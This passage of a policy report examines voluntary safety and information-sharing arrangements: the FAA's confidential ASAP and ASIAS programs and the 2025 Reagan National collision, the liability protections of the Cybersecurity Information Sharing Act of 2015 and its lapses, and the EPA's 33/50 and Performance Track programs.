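All four programs came back within months of each other. In January 2009, at the FAA's urging, Delta and its pilots agreed on a revised program similar to the one at Northwest, which had just merged with Delta. American's program returned on March 27, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009). US Airways had restored its program by the time the inspector general reported in May, and AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* says Comair rejoined around then.

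Four lapses were few compared with the nearly 170 programs in place at the end of 2008. American started a program for its 18,000 flight attendants while its pilots' program had lapsed. Still, the lapses suggest that a regulator's promise not to punish people isn't enough if their employer can punish them for the same event.

The foundation and others estimated that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The estimate is hard to check because nobody can count the reports that pilots decide not to file. In 2008, a review team appointed by the transportation secretary interviewed regulators and industry representatives, who unanimously supported the programs and agreed that most of the information wouldn't otherwise surface.

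### How ASIAS keeps the data confidential

At first, ASAP reports stayed on each airline's computers. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter and made three safety improvements, but the FAA inspector's summary didn't describe the other reports, so another airline with the same problems couldn't have learned from them.

In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to pool such data. ASIAS combines ASAP reports with flight recorder data, which airlines collect through flight operational quality assurance programs. For example, a recorder shows how steeply a plane descended, and a pilot's report may explain why. Analysts can add weather, radar and other records from outside the airlines.

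The MITRE Corporation holds the airlines' data as a trusted third party that is neither regulator nor competitor. Its independence from the FAA is limited because it runs a research center that the agency sponsors. But each airline signs a memorandum with MITRE, rather than the FAA, on how MITRE may collect, store, use and distribute the data.

Before sending anything, the airline removes details that identify the crew and the company. According to ASIAS, each contributor still owns its data, and no other participant can access it directly. In *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015), an FAA analyst said the agency couldn't see data on specific operators or use the system for enforcement. Because the FAA doesn't possess the data, the public can't obtain it from the agency through a freedom of information request.

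The FAA receives some voluntary safety information directly. Under part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, the agency can protect this information from public disclosure, but it must first issue an order explaining why. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) is the order that covers ASAP reports.

An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every ASIAS analysis, so the FAA couldn't search the data for violations on its own. The board has since become the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which has one chair from government and one from industry. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed extending part 193 protection to the team's work and its registry of safety issues. The protection would not cover possible crimes, substance abuse, falsification, or reckless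 or intentional conduct.

### What airlines get back

ASIAS gives members benchmarks, which let an airline compare its own record with pooled data from others. An airline can see whether its planes approach a certain runway too fast more often than average, but not which rivals do better. Members can also propose and join detailed studies, and see the results early.

Airlines that contribute data to ASIAS get only modestly better access to its findings in return. Rosenkrans (2011) reports in *No Turning Back* that airlines outside ASIAS still had access to most of the findings, partly through twice-yearly meetings on safety problems. But contributing takes little extra work for an airline that already collects the data. Small operators may gain the most from pooling, because a company with a few business jets might fly only 1,000 times a year, too few flights to produce useful statistics.

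ASIAS grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 40 by November 2011 and 45 by August 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that it had 41 by September 2020, which the FAA said represented 99 percent of air carrier operations. Mergers may explain the drop. The FAA analyst told Rosenkrans in 2015 that members had withdrawn after mergers or bankruptcies, but never because someone had misused their data.

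Some of the growth may have come from government pressure as well as trust. After the 2009 Colgan Air crash, the FAA publicly urged airlines to set up Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP) and flight-recorder programs.

The 99 percent figure also doesn't mean that ASIAS has complete data on almost every flight. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) gave a similar figure, 95 percent, when ASIAS had 44 airlines. But only 24 of them supplied flight-recorder data, which covered about 41 percent of operations. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its recorder data because it lacked staff to download the rest. The FAA and MITRE could ask for better data but not require it.

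### What protection costs the regulator

The rules that reassure airlines can also keep useful information from their inspectors. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to confidential ASIAS data, mainly for people who managed the program or served on its safety teams. Most inspectors never saw the data, which FAA officials said was never meant for overseeing airlines.

The inspector general surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew about ASIAS, 216 said access to national trends would improve their oversight. If ASIAS found a recurring problem with one type of aircraft, for example, inspectors could look for it at every airline that flew that type.

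The FAA could share such trends without breaking its promise. The inspector general recommended giving inspectors only pooled data that didn't identify any airline. The FAA had already agreed to do this by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. It hadn't settled which office would send out the trends, and it wanted to combine them with a new inspection system that was two years late. In 2021 the inspector general found that inspectors still had no access to national trends.

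Airlines will trust ASIAS only if inspectors can't get some information from it, such as which airline has the worst record. But the missing trends seem to result more from the FAA's poor organization than from confidentiality.

The FAA was also slow to make ASIAS able to predict accidents. In 2013 it planned to add predictive tools through 2018, but by 2021 it didn't expect to integrate them fully until 2025. The inspector general blamed the delay on the time needed to develop automated tools and methods. Airlines also classified similar events differently, and some important details appeared only in the text of reports. Voluntary reporting contributes to these problems because the FAA can't impose a standard format, but dropping the protection from punishment wouldn't solve them.

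Secrecy has sometimes deprived the FAA of useful information. In 2007 the inspector general reported that meaningful details of a runway incident at Chicago O'Hare were lost after the committee accepted the report into ASAP. Protection can also hide weak fixes. At one airline, pilots' failure to complete checklists was among the most serious problems in early 2006, and it appeared again in the next two quarterly reports. Inspectors reported such repeated problems to headquarters without checking whether the airline's response had worked.

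### The 2025 midair collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found that the FAA had let helicopters fly directly beneath a landing path and hadn't acted on data showing repeated close encounters (summarized in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

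Several databases contained warnings. The table draws on the analysis that NTSB chairwoman Homendy gave Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Some of the periods extend past the collision.

| Source | Evidence near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports in ASIAS | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch had limited access |
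| Air traffic controllers' voluntary reports | 520 reports on all subjects, January 2011 to August 2023 | The air traffic branch had access |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance commands, detected from the ground | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
| ARIA, an FAA system that flags risky encounters | 390 a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor this measure |
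| PDARS, an FAA system based on radar | 5.6 a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to 2025 | The FAA did not use it to track close encounters |

These counts aren't comparable, because each source defines a close encounter differently. Many of the 390 monthly encounters probably didn't alarm the pilots, who may have had the other aircraft in sight. But these encounters still show why a regulator shouldn't rely on voluntary reports alone, since people report only what they notice and consider dangerous.

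ASIAS missed an opportunity by not monitoring two of these sources. But the NTSB mainly criticized the FAA's air traffic branch, which had access to most of the data and still didn't recognize the risk. ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers didn't classify any of them as a near collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how dangerous the encounter was.

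After a helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating the route that the Army crew would later use. The FAA didn't act. It also rejected a proposal to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, arguing in part that the term "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground.

Weak data sharing made the problem harder for others to see. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it couldn't see the data from ARIA or PDARS. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, request FAA data or routinely use what the FAA published. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off collision alarms in passing jets, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

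Confidentiality doesn't explain most of this, because the two radar-based systems belonged to the FAA and didn't depend on a promise to any pilot or airline. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify the operators involved. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026) reports that, a year after the collision, Homendy told senators the FAA had started to evaluate its data but still hadn't adopted a simple definition of a close call. The Department of Transportation said the FAA would consider the recommendations diligently.

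The investigation also found that protection from punishment has limits. Controllers said they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she retired. Rules that protect employees when they file a report may not protect them if they keep pressing managers to act on it.

In the Army unit, by contrast, investigators found a generally non-punitive atmosphere, yet pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The pilots didn't explain why. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that pilots also fail to report because reporting takes effort or they doubt that anything will change.

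### How much safer did data sharing make flying?

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to figures in Rosenkrans's 2015 article. ASIAS can't have caused much of this decline, because it started in 2007 with only 11 airlines.

The FAA gives much of the credit to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership founded in 1998. The team studied the causes of past accidents and agreed on preventive measures, which airlines adopted voluntarily. This supports the case for voluntary cooperation, but the team started with known accidents, and confidential reports matter most for mistakes that don't cause an accident. ASAP and flight-recorder programs may have helped individual airlines during those years, but their contribution is hard to separate from the team's work and from improvements in aircraft and training.

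ASIAS's later contribution is uncertain too. Of the 76 safety measures that the team identified between 2007 and 2013, only five came from confidential ASIAS data. One of these reduced false or unnecessary terrain warnings, after a study of Northern California helped analysts find other places with the same problem. A count of measures doesn't show how many accidents each prevented, so the five could have mattered more than their number suggests. Researchers also can't easily compare members with non-members, because nearly every large airline is a member and non-members receive many of the same findings.

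Better evidence supports the claim that analysts can use ASIAS to check whether a safety measure is working. The team had encouraged pilots to abandon a landing if the plane's approach was unstable. By monitoring routine flights, ASIAS analysts found that this measure needed improvement, and they could identify the airports and procedures with the most unstable approaches. They couldn't have learned this from accident investigations alone, since most unstable approaches end in a safe landing.

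## Protection from lawsuits under the 2015 US cyber-sharing law

A regulator can promise not to punish a company, but that doesn't stop anyone else from suing. Blocking those lawsuits takes a liability shield, a legal rule that protects a company from being sued over what it does or shares under an arrangement. Creating one normally requires a statute.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat information with each other, with information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) or with the government. The Act is often called CISA 2015, but it is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Congress has let the Act expire twice, so companies lost this protection and then got it back. These lapses make it possible to examine whether the protection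 affects how much companies share.

### Five kinds of protection

Suppose hackers break into a bank, and the bank wants to warn other banks and the government. Its customers might sue it for passing on their data, and sharing information with competitors could raise antitrust questions. If the bank reports to an agency, a journalist could request the report, and a regulator could use it against the bank. The bank might also lose the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

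The Act deals with each of these risks separately. The table draws on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | Blocks lawsuits over sharing that meets the Act's conditions | Sharing with the government must go through set channels |
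| Antitrust exemption | Lets competitors exchange threat information and help each other respond | Price fixing and similar conduct stay illegal |
| Public-records exemption | Keeps what a company shares out of reach of freedom of information requests | Covers only information shared under the Act |
| Preserved privilege | Lets a company share without giving up legal privilege or trade secret protection | Creates no new privilege |
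| Limits on regulators | Stops agencies from using the information to regulate or punish lawful activity | Agencies may still use it to help write cybersecurity rules |

Only private entities get the immunity and the antitrust exemption. State and local governments count as private when they provide utilities such as water or electricity, but a school district that belongs to the Multi-State ISAC has no immunity under the Act.

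### What a company must do to qualify

To get the Act's protection, a company must:

1. share a threat indicator or a defensive measure
2. share it for a cybersecurity purpose
3. check it first, by hand or with software, and remove any personal information that the company knows is not directly related to the threat
4. protect the information against unauthorized access

The Act's definition of an indicator covers more than internet addresses. For example, an engineering company may describe the types of files that hackers stole from it, to warn similar companies. Background information can also qualify if a recipient needs it to understand the attack, so the Act's definitions probably aren't the reason AIS data has so little context.

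To have immunity when sharing with the federal government, a company must also use CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system, its web form or email, or another CISA program that receives indicators in these ways. There are two exceptions: a company keeps its immunity when it talks to its own regulator about a threat, or when it follows up with any agency on an indicator it has already shared properly. A company that first sends an indicator straight to the FBI loses immunity but keeps the Act's other protections.

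If a bank sends an indicator to FS-ISAC, which passes it to the government, each transfer must meet the Act's conditions separately. Sharing that doesn't meet them loses the Act's protection but isn't necessarily illegal. The Act doesn't authorize companies to retaliate against hackers by damaging their computers.

The Act keeps sharing voluntary. According to the codified text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, it doesn't let agencies require sharing, make grants or contracts depend on it, or withhold indicators from companies that contribute none. Unless Congress changed the law, AIS therefore probably couldn't adopt the Cyber Threat Alliance's rule that only contributors receive data.

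### Does the shield protect carelessness?

One objection to liability shields is that they let companies escape responsibility for poor security or for mishandling customers' data. Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring networks and sharing threat information, so it gives little protection to companies with careless security. If a bank ignores a software update for a year and hackers use the flaw to steal customers' records, the customers can still sue over the theft, even though the Act protects the bank from lawsuits over warning other banks.

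The privacy objection is stronger. A company must remove only the irrelevant personal information it knows about, so a company that checks superficially may have less to remove. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent reviews by inspectors general haven't found personal information shared in violation of the Act. This is reassuring, but sharing information that a company failed to notice might not count as a violation.

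The public-records exemption also prevents customers from using a records request to see what a company told the government about an attack. Congress could narrow the law's protections to address these problems, but each new condition gives a company's lawyers another reason to hesitate before approving a warning that other companies may need within hours.

### The argument for a shield

The case for the Act rests on three claims:

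1. Companies hold information about attacks that would help others.
2. Legal risk stops them from sharing it.
3. A shield removes that risk.

Companies hold useful information. The victim of an attack is often the first to see the evidence, and members of the Cyber Threat Alliance exchanged hundreds of millions of indicators in its first five years.

Protection from lawsuits can remove much of the legal risk, but that may not be enough to make companies share information. Participation in AIS fell by more than half while the Act was fully in force. In the earlier model, a company does better by complying than by cheating if m + r + ps > c + l, where l is the expected legal cost. AIS gives contributors no special benefit (r = 0) and doesn't penalize companies that don't share (ps = 0). Even if the Act cuts l to zero, sharing is worthwhile only if m, the company's own gain from contributing,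 exceeds c, the cost of preparing the information.

It is harder to judge whether legal risk was stopping companies from sharing. Antitrust law probably wasn't a serious danger. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the department had reached a similar conclusion in 2000. On antitrust, the Act mainly gave companies certainty about something that was probably legal already. That certainty can still matter because most of the benefit of a warning goes to others, so even a small chance of an expensive lawsuit may outweigh what the company sharing it gains.

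*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, argues that the Act let companies share information without fear of "costly, crippling litigation". It also credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that targeted US telecommunications networks. It quotes an FBI official who says the industry's cooperation helped contain the hackers, but the quotation doesn't mention the Act.

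*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts consulted by GAO also thought uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. These are opinions, but the law's lapses give some evidence of how companies actually behaved.

### What happened when the Act lapsed

The Act has had three short extensions since its original expiry date. *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, advice to companies from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the terms of the first. Wiley Rein describes the second, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports the third in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

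| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expires after almost ten years |
| November 12, 2025 | The bill that ends a government shutdown restores it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The Act expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending law restores it until September 30, 2026, and applies it retroactively from the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill extends it to December 11, 2026 |

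The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second three days. Companies could still share information during a lapse, but the Act did not protect new sharing. Anything they had shared earlier stayed protected, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explains.

Mayer Brown, another law firm, warned three days into the first lapse that sharing "may be chilled". The Congressional Research Service wrote that without the Act, companies' ability to exchange threat information, and even the market for cybersecurity services, "may collapse". Its briefing still contained this warning in May 2026, after both lapses.

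Information sharing does not seem to have collapsed. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* reported that companies had been able to keep sharing under short extensions of the Act, though with some effects. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share and others from sharing more.

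Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he has little reason to play down the harm from its lapse. But his observation is weak evidence about how companies would behave without protection from lawsuits, because the Act was in force for all but about six and a half weeks of the year he described. His alliance's members are also among the companies least likely to stop sharing, because they would lose access to the alliance's data.

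Companies also had reason to expect that Congress would restore their protection retroactively. During the fall 2025 shutdown, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to do so, and the February 2026 law did. A company that expected this would have seen little extra risk in sharing during the lapse.

Contracts may have filled some of the gap. Morrison Foerster advised companies to revisit their sharing agreements and record their reasons for sharing. Members of an ISAC can agree to keep each other's information confidential, and FS-ISAC already had rules on who could see what. But a contract between two banks can't stop a customer from suing either of them or exempt them from antitrust law. It is not known how many companies changed their agreements.

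The biggest problem is that nobody has a good count of how much companies share. The inspector general's figures for AIS are annual and end in 2024, before the first lapse, and a single participant can change them by millions. Private exchanges, such as a phone call between two security teams, mostly leave no public record. If sharing had fallen by a fifth during that six-week lapse, outsiders might not have noticed.

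Even a measured drop would have been hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with the shutdown. Daniel also told Roll Call that the government was issuing fewer cyber alerts, which he blamed on cuts to staff and budgets rather than on the Act.

ISACs could run a better test with their own records. Local governments that don't provide utilities never had the Act's immunity or antitrust exemption, so they had less to lose from a lapse. If companies' contributions fell more than those governments' did in October 2025 and recovered after November 12, the temporary loss of legal protection would be a likely cause.

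The evidence so far is against the prediction that sharing would suddenly collapse, at least among organizations that already share. It doesn't show what would happen if companies expected to go without protection from lawsuits for years.

### How an expiry date lets unrelated disputes end an arrangement

Renewing the Act has broad support. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend it through 2035, with some changes. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked Congress for a straightforward extension. Thirty-five business groups requested a ten-year renewal on November 1, 2026, arguing that how quickly defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

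The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support one only if it includes an amendment barring federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects partly to the agency CISA's attempts to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech and said it had already ended. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act.

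Paul's amendment may be worth passing, but it has little to do with whether one company can safely warn another about a hacker. The expiry date connects the two issues. If the Act were permanent, Paul would need a majority in Congress to change it. Because it expires, he can use his position to hold up a long-term renewal until he gets the amendment, even if most members want the Act to continue.

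Congress has attached the short extensions to spending bills, which also exposes the Act to unrelated disputes. Government funding and the Act both expire on December 11, 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress would most likely keep the government open with another stopgap lasting into February or March. Henderson (2026), in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*, reported that by December 4 the biggest obstacle to a deal was Democrats' demand to limit funding for the war with Iran. A disagreement about Iran could therefore cause the Act's third lapse.

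Congress could avoid the spending fight by renewing the Act through the annual defense bill. The House version would renew the Act for ten years, but Starks reports that the Senate version doesn't include the extension. Paul has objected to earlier attempts to renew the Act this way.

Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law that might threaten privacy or become outdated, and the Act needs updating. Its definitions don't specifically mention AI or the equipment that connects computers to physical systems such as pipelines. Daniel would like it to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. He favors renewing the current text for a medium term, so that Congress has time to revise it.

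So far, Congress has mostly responded to the deadlines by setting new ones. Daniel told Roll Call that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy questions. Congress could instead make the Act permanent and schedule regular reviews, so the protection would continue unless a majority voted to end it. The Congressional Research Service lists an indefinite extension among the options. The airlines' reporting programs had the same weakness as the Act when they needed renewal every two years.

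Repeated short extensions probably harm recruitment the most. Established members have already paid for software, trained staff and negotiated agreements. A company deciding whether to join would have to make those investments now, when the latest extension guarantees only about ten weeks of protection.

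## The government's part: threats, rewards and changes of administration

A voluntary arrangement depends on how both its members and the government act. Officials can give companies a reason to join by threatening to regulate them or by offering rewards such as fewer inspections. They can also take those reasons away, as when Congress let the cyber-sharing law expire and when the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC. Two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programs, 33/50 and Performance Track, provide the best evidence on how companies respond to official rewards and what happens when a new administration withdraws them.

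### Regulatory threat

Regulatory threat is the prospect that binding rules will follow if a voluntary arrangement fails. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $10 million and has a 60 percent chance of passing. The company's expected cost is $6 million, so it will accept voluntary measures that cost up to that amount if they remove the threat. If the chance of the rule passing falls to 10 percent, perhaps after an election, the company will accept measures that cost up to $1 million. If it has already promised to spend $6 million, it then has a reason to break that promise.

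Segerson and Miceli analyze this kind of bargain between regulators and polluters in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they explain why both sides might prefer an agreement to a law. Companies can often comply more cheaply if they choose their own methods, and the government may spend less on administration.

To extend the example, suppose the rule would cut pollution by 100 tons, and the company could make any cut for 20 percent less if it chose the method itself.

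| Chance of the rule | Expected cut without an agreement | Largest cut the company would agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 tons | 75 tons |
| 10% | 10 tons | 12.5 tons |

With a strong threat, any agreement between 60 and 75 tons leaves both sides better off, and the outcome depends on who bargains better. With a weak threat, both can still gain, but the agreement will achieve little.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, account for the cost of campaigning for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but the campaign to win it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily make changes worth 7, the law would add only 3, so a campaign costing 4 is no longer worthwhile. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the public gains 7 instead of 6.

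Using US data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases when membership in conservation groups grew. The researchers treat growing membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. This is indirect evidence that companies were trying to forestall a law, because growing membership could also affect them in other ways, such as through complaints from neighbors.

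A threat against a whole industry also invites free riding, since every company benefits if the threat goes away. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some companies still have a reason to take part. Suppose ten similar companies each face an expected cost of 6 from a tax, and they can prevent it by meeting an industry-wide target that costs 28 in total. Five companies could share the work for 5.6 each, which is less than 6. If one left, the other four would have to pay 7 each and would give up, so the one that left would face the tax too. All five therefore have a reason to stay, while the other five pay nothing.

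### When a voluntary program delays a better law

Companies may be able to weaken a threat without doing much. In the pollution example, suppose the company spends 1 on a program that cuts 12.5 tons and lowers the chance of the rule from 60 to 30 percent. The company saves 3 in expected costs, but the expected cut in pollution falls from 60 tons to at most 42.5, which leaves the public worse off.

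Critics of industry self-regulation have long suspected that governments sometimes use it to avoid regulating. Cunningham quotes the criminologist John Braithwaite, who wrote that it is sometimes "a strategy to give the government an excuse for not doing its job".

The harm a voluntary program does by delaying a better law depends on whether that law was likely to pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that government programs offering companies publicity and technical help may be "weak tools" that officials use when political opposition rules out a tax. Coglianese and Nash explain that the EPA turned to voluntary programs after Congress had almost stopped passing environmental laws. If a law has no chance of passing, a voluntary program can't delay it, but companies also have little reason to make large sacrifices to prevent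 it.

### Unofficial rewards in 33/50

The 33/50 program aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. The EPA offered members certificates, publicity and a chance to share information about cleaner technology. It invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 accepted.

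The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining officially had no effect on how regulators treated a company. Innes and Sam (2008) tested this in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, using data on 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their plants from 1989 to 1995. If members could expect gentler treatment, the companies under the most scrutiny should have been the most eager to join.

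The results fit this prediction. Companies with more inspections in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join, and a recent enforcement action, such as a violation notice or a lawsuit, raised the likelihood of joining by about 12 percentage points. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, membership had cut inspections of a company's plants by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 percent. They controlled for the plants' pollution, so these reductions don't simply reflect regulators paying less attention to cleaner plants.

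These estimates depend on adjustments for company size and other differences. In the unadjusted data, the average number of inspections per plant rose by about the same amount for members and non-members. But the share of members' plants that regulators inspected in a given year fell from 32 to 30 percent after the program began, while the share for non-members rose from 25 to 28 percent.

Researchers disagree about what the public got in return. Innes and Sam find that participation reduced members' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attribute the decline between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the program. Innes and Sam also allowed for a general trend, so the disagreement isn't just about whether to account for one.

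Members in Innes and Sam's sample had cut their releases by only 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-members. This does not fit critics' suggestion that companies joined because they had almost reached the goals already. However, between 70 and 85 percent of the program's estimated effect came in 1992, its first full year. Companies can make some cuts that quickly, but larger changes to a factory usually take longer, so some of the projects behind these cuts were probably under way before the companies joined.

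In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that made their own commitment to the EPA with other plants of participating companies. In a sample of 2,034 plants, they found that a plant's commitment wasn't associated with lower releases. This is evidence against the value of an individual plant's promise, but it is weaker evidence against the program as a whole, because a company's pledge could lead it to cut pollution at any of its plants.

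If Innes and Sam are right about pollution, the EPA got a large and rapid reduction while giving up little in return. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, regulators relaxed their scrutiny of some of the largest polluters and got nothing for it. Either way, members couldn't rely on the reward, because the EPA had denied offering it and they would have had no grounds for complaint if inspectors had withdrawn it.

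### Official rewards in Performance Track

The EPA made its rewards explicit in Performance Track, which it launched in 2000, near the end of the Clinton administration. To join, a plant needed a good record of obeying environmental law, a system for managing its environmental effects, goals that went beyond legal requirements and a community outreach program. In return, the EPA made it a low priority for routine inspections. Members could also store hazardous waste for two or three times the normal period and report some air pollution less often.

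These benefits were worth little to most members. Coglianese and Nash cite a 2004 EPA estimate that the benefits would save the average plant about $1,350 a year. In a 2006 survey, members ranked regulatory benefits last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

The program was easy to enter. The EPA admitted three-quarters of applicants and helped many of them correct their applications. It called members "top performers", but it never compared them with similar plants that hadn't applied. The available comparisons give a mixed picture:

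- The EPA's inspector general found that 22 of 27 members had lower toxic releases than the average for their industry.
- The inspector general also found that 13 of 35 members had more compliance problems than average.
- Consultants who ranked 129 members by the health risk from their toxic releases placed 83 of them in the riskier half of all reporting plants.

The consultants' ranking didn't adjust for plant size, so it may make large but well-run plants look bad. Still, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could never show that the program's members were leaders. Managers told the two researchers that joining was easy because their plants already did much of what the program required.

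Checking did improve one part of the program. In 2003 the EPA visited 24 members and found that 15 had inadequate environmental management systems, though their applications had rarely shown this. It asked plants with poor systems to withdraw and required new applicants to get outside certification. Inadequate systems became less common after that.

### Rewards that belonged to the states

The EPA couldn't deliver some of the rewards by itself. US environmental law lets the agency delegate much of its work to the states, which carry out many inspections and issue many permits. State inspectors could still visit a plant that the EPA had promised to inspect less.

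By September 2006, only 15 states had agreed to make members a low priority for state inspections, some with conditions. Only 16 had agreed to let members store hazardous waste for longer. The EPA had asked states to inspect members less often, but it also judged state environmental agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out. This discouraged states from cooperating, because those that did fewer inspections risked a worse evaluation.

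Offering more valuable rewards would have created another problem, because officials tend to make programs with better rewards harder to enter. They face criticism if they reward a company that doesn't deserve it. Coglianese and Nash use the term "paradox of participation" for the result, which is that programs with better rewards attract fewer members. SunWise, an EPA program that offered little more than an information packet about sun protection, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which offered companies faster review of new chemicals but required days of training, had eight.

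State programs with several levels of membership followed the same pattern. In 2012, Virginia had 150 members at its least demanding level and 38 at its most demanding. Companies evidently didn't think the extra rewards were worth the extra work, although some plants may not have qualified for the top level.

### The end of Performance Track

The Bush administration made Performance Track a central part of its environmental policy. *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program* (Shiffman, 2009) reports that the administration doubled the program's membership and quadrupled its budget to $4.7 million. This support also tied the program to one administration's view of regulation. Lisa Jackson, who ended the program, had earlier called it "window-dressing".

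Jackson's decision in March 2009 reflected evidence about the program's performance as well as a change in politics. The inspector general had reported two years earlier that only two of 30 plants met all their commitments. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that plants had met more than half of them. A newspaper investigation then found that members had paid $15.25 million in fines since 2003, including $10.25 million from the chemical company DuPont. A senior official told Shiffman, who worked for the newspaper, that its findings had influenced the decision and that the program "wasn't doing what it was created to do".

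Some EPA staff also thought voluntary programs took resources from regulation. In 2010 Gina McCarthy, who ran the agency's air office, said it might need to move resources from voluntary programs to regulatory ones. A change of administration can therefore hurt an arrangement if the new government dislikes regulation, because that weakens the threat that keeps companies cooperating, but also if it favors regulation, because it may see the arrangement as a distraction.

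The EPA dismantled the program quickly. It canceled its agreements with state agencies and told members to stop calling themselves members, although they could keep displaying their certificates. In June 2009 it told its staff to immediately stop providing the rewards. It also removed the markers that identified members in its enforcement database, so that inspectors would treat those plants like any other.

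Even rewards that the EPA had written into formal regulations disappeared. For example, a 2004 regulation allowed only members of the program to report some air pollution less often, so no plant qualified after the EPA closed the program.

A poor record makes closing a program easier to justify, but a new administration may still keep it. The EPA had modeled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs, through which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognizes workplaces with good safety practices. OSHA's program began in 1982 and was still running in 2013, after four changes of president, though it had similar weaknesses. Journalists at the Center for Public Integrity found that about 13 percent of its sites had worse safety records than comparable businesses.

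### Why a government cannot bind its successors

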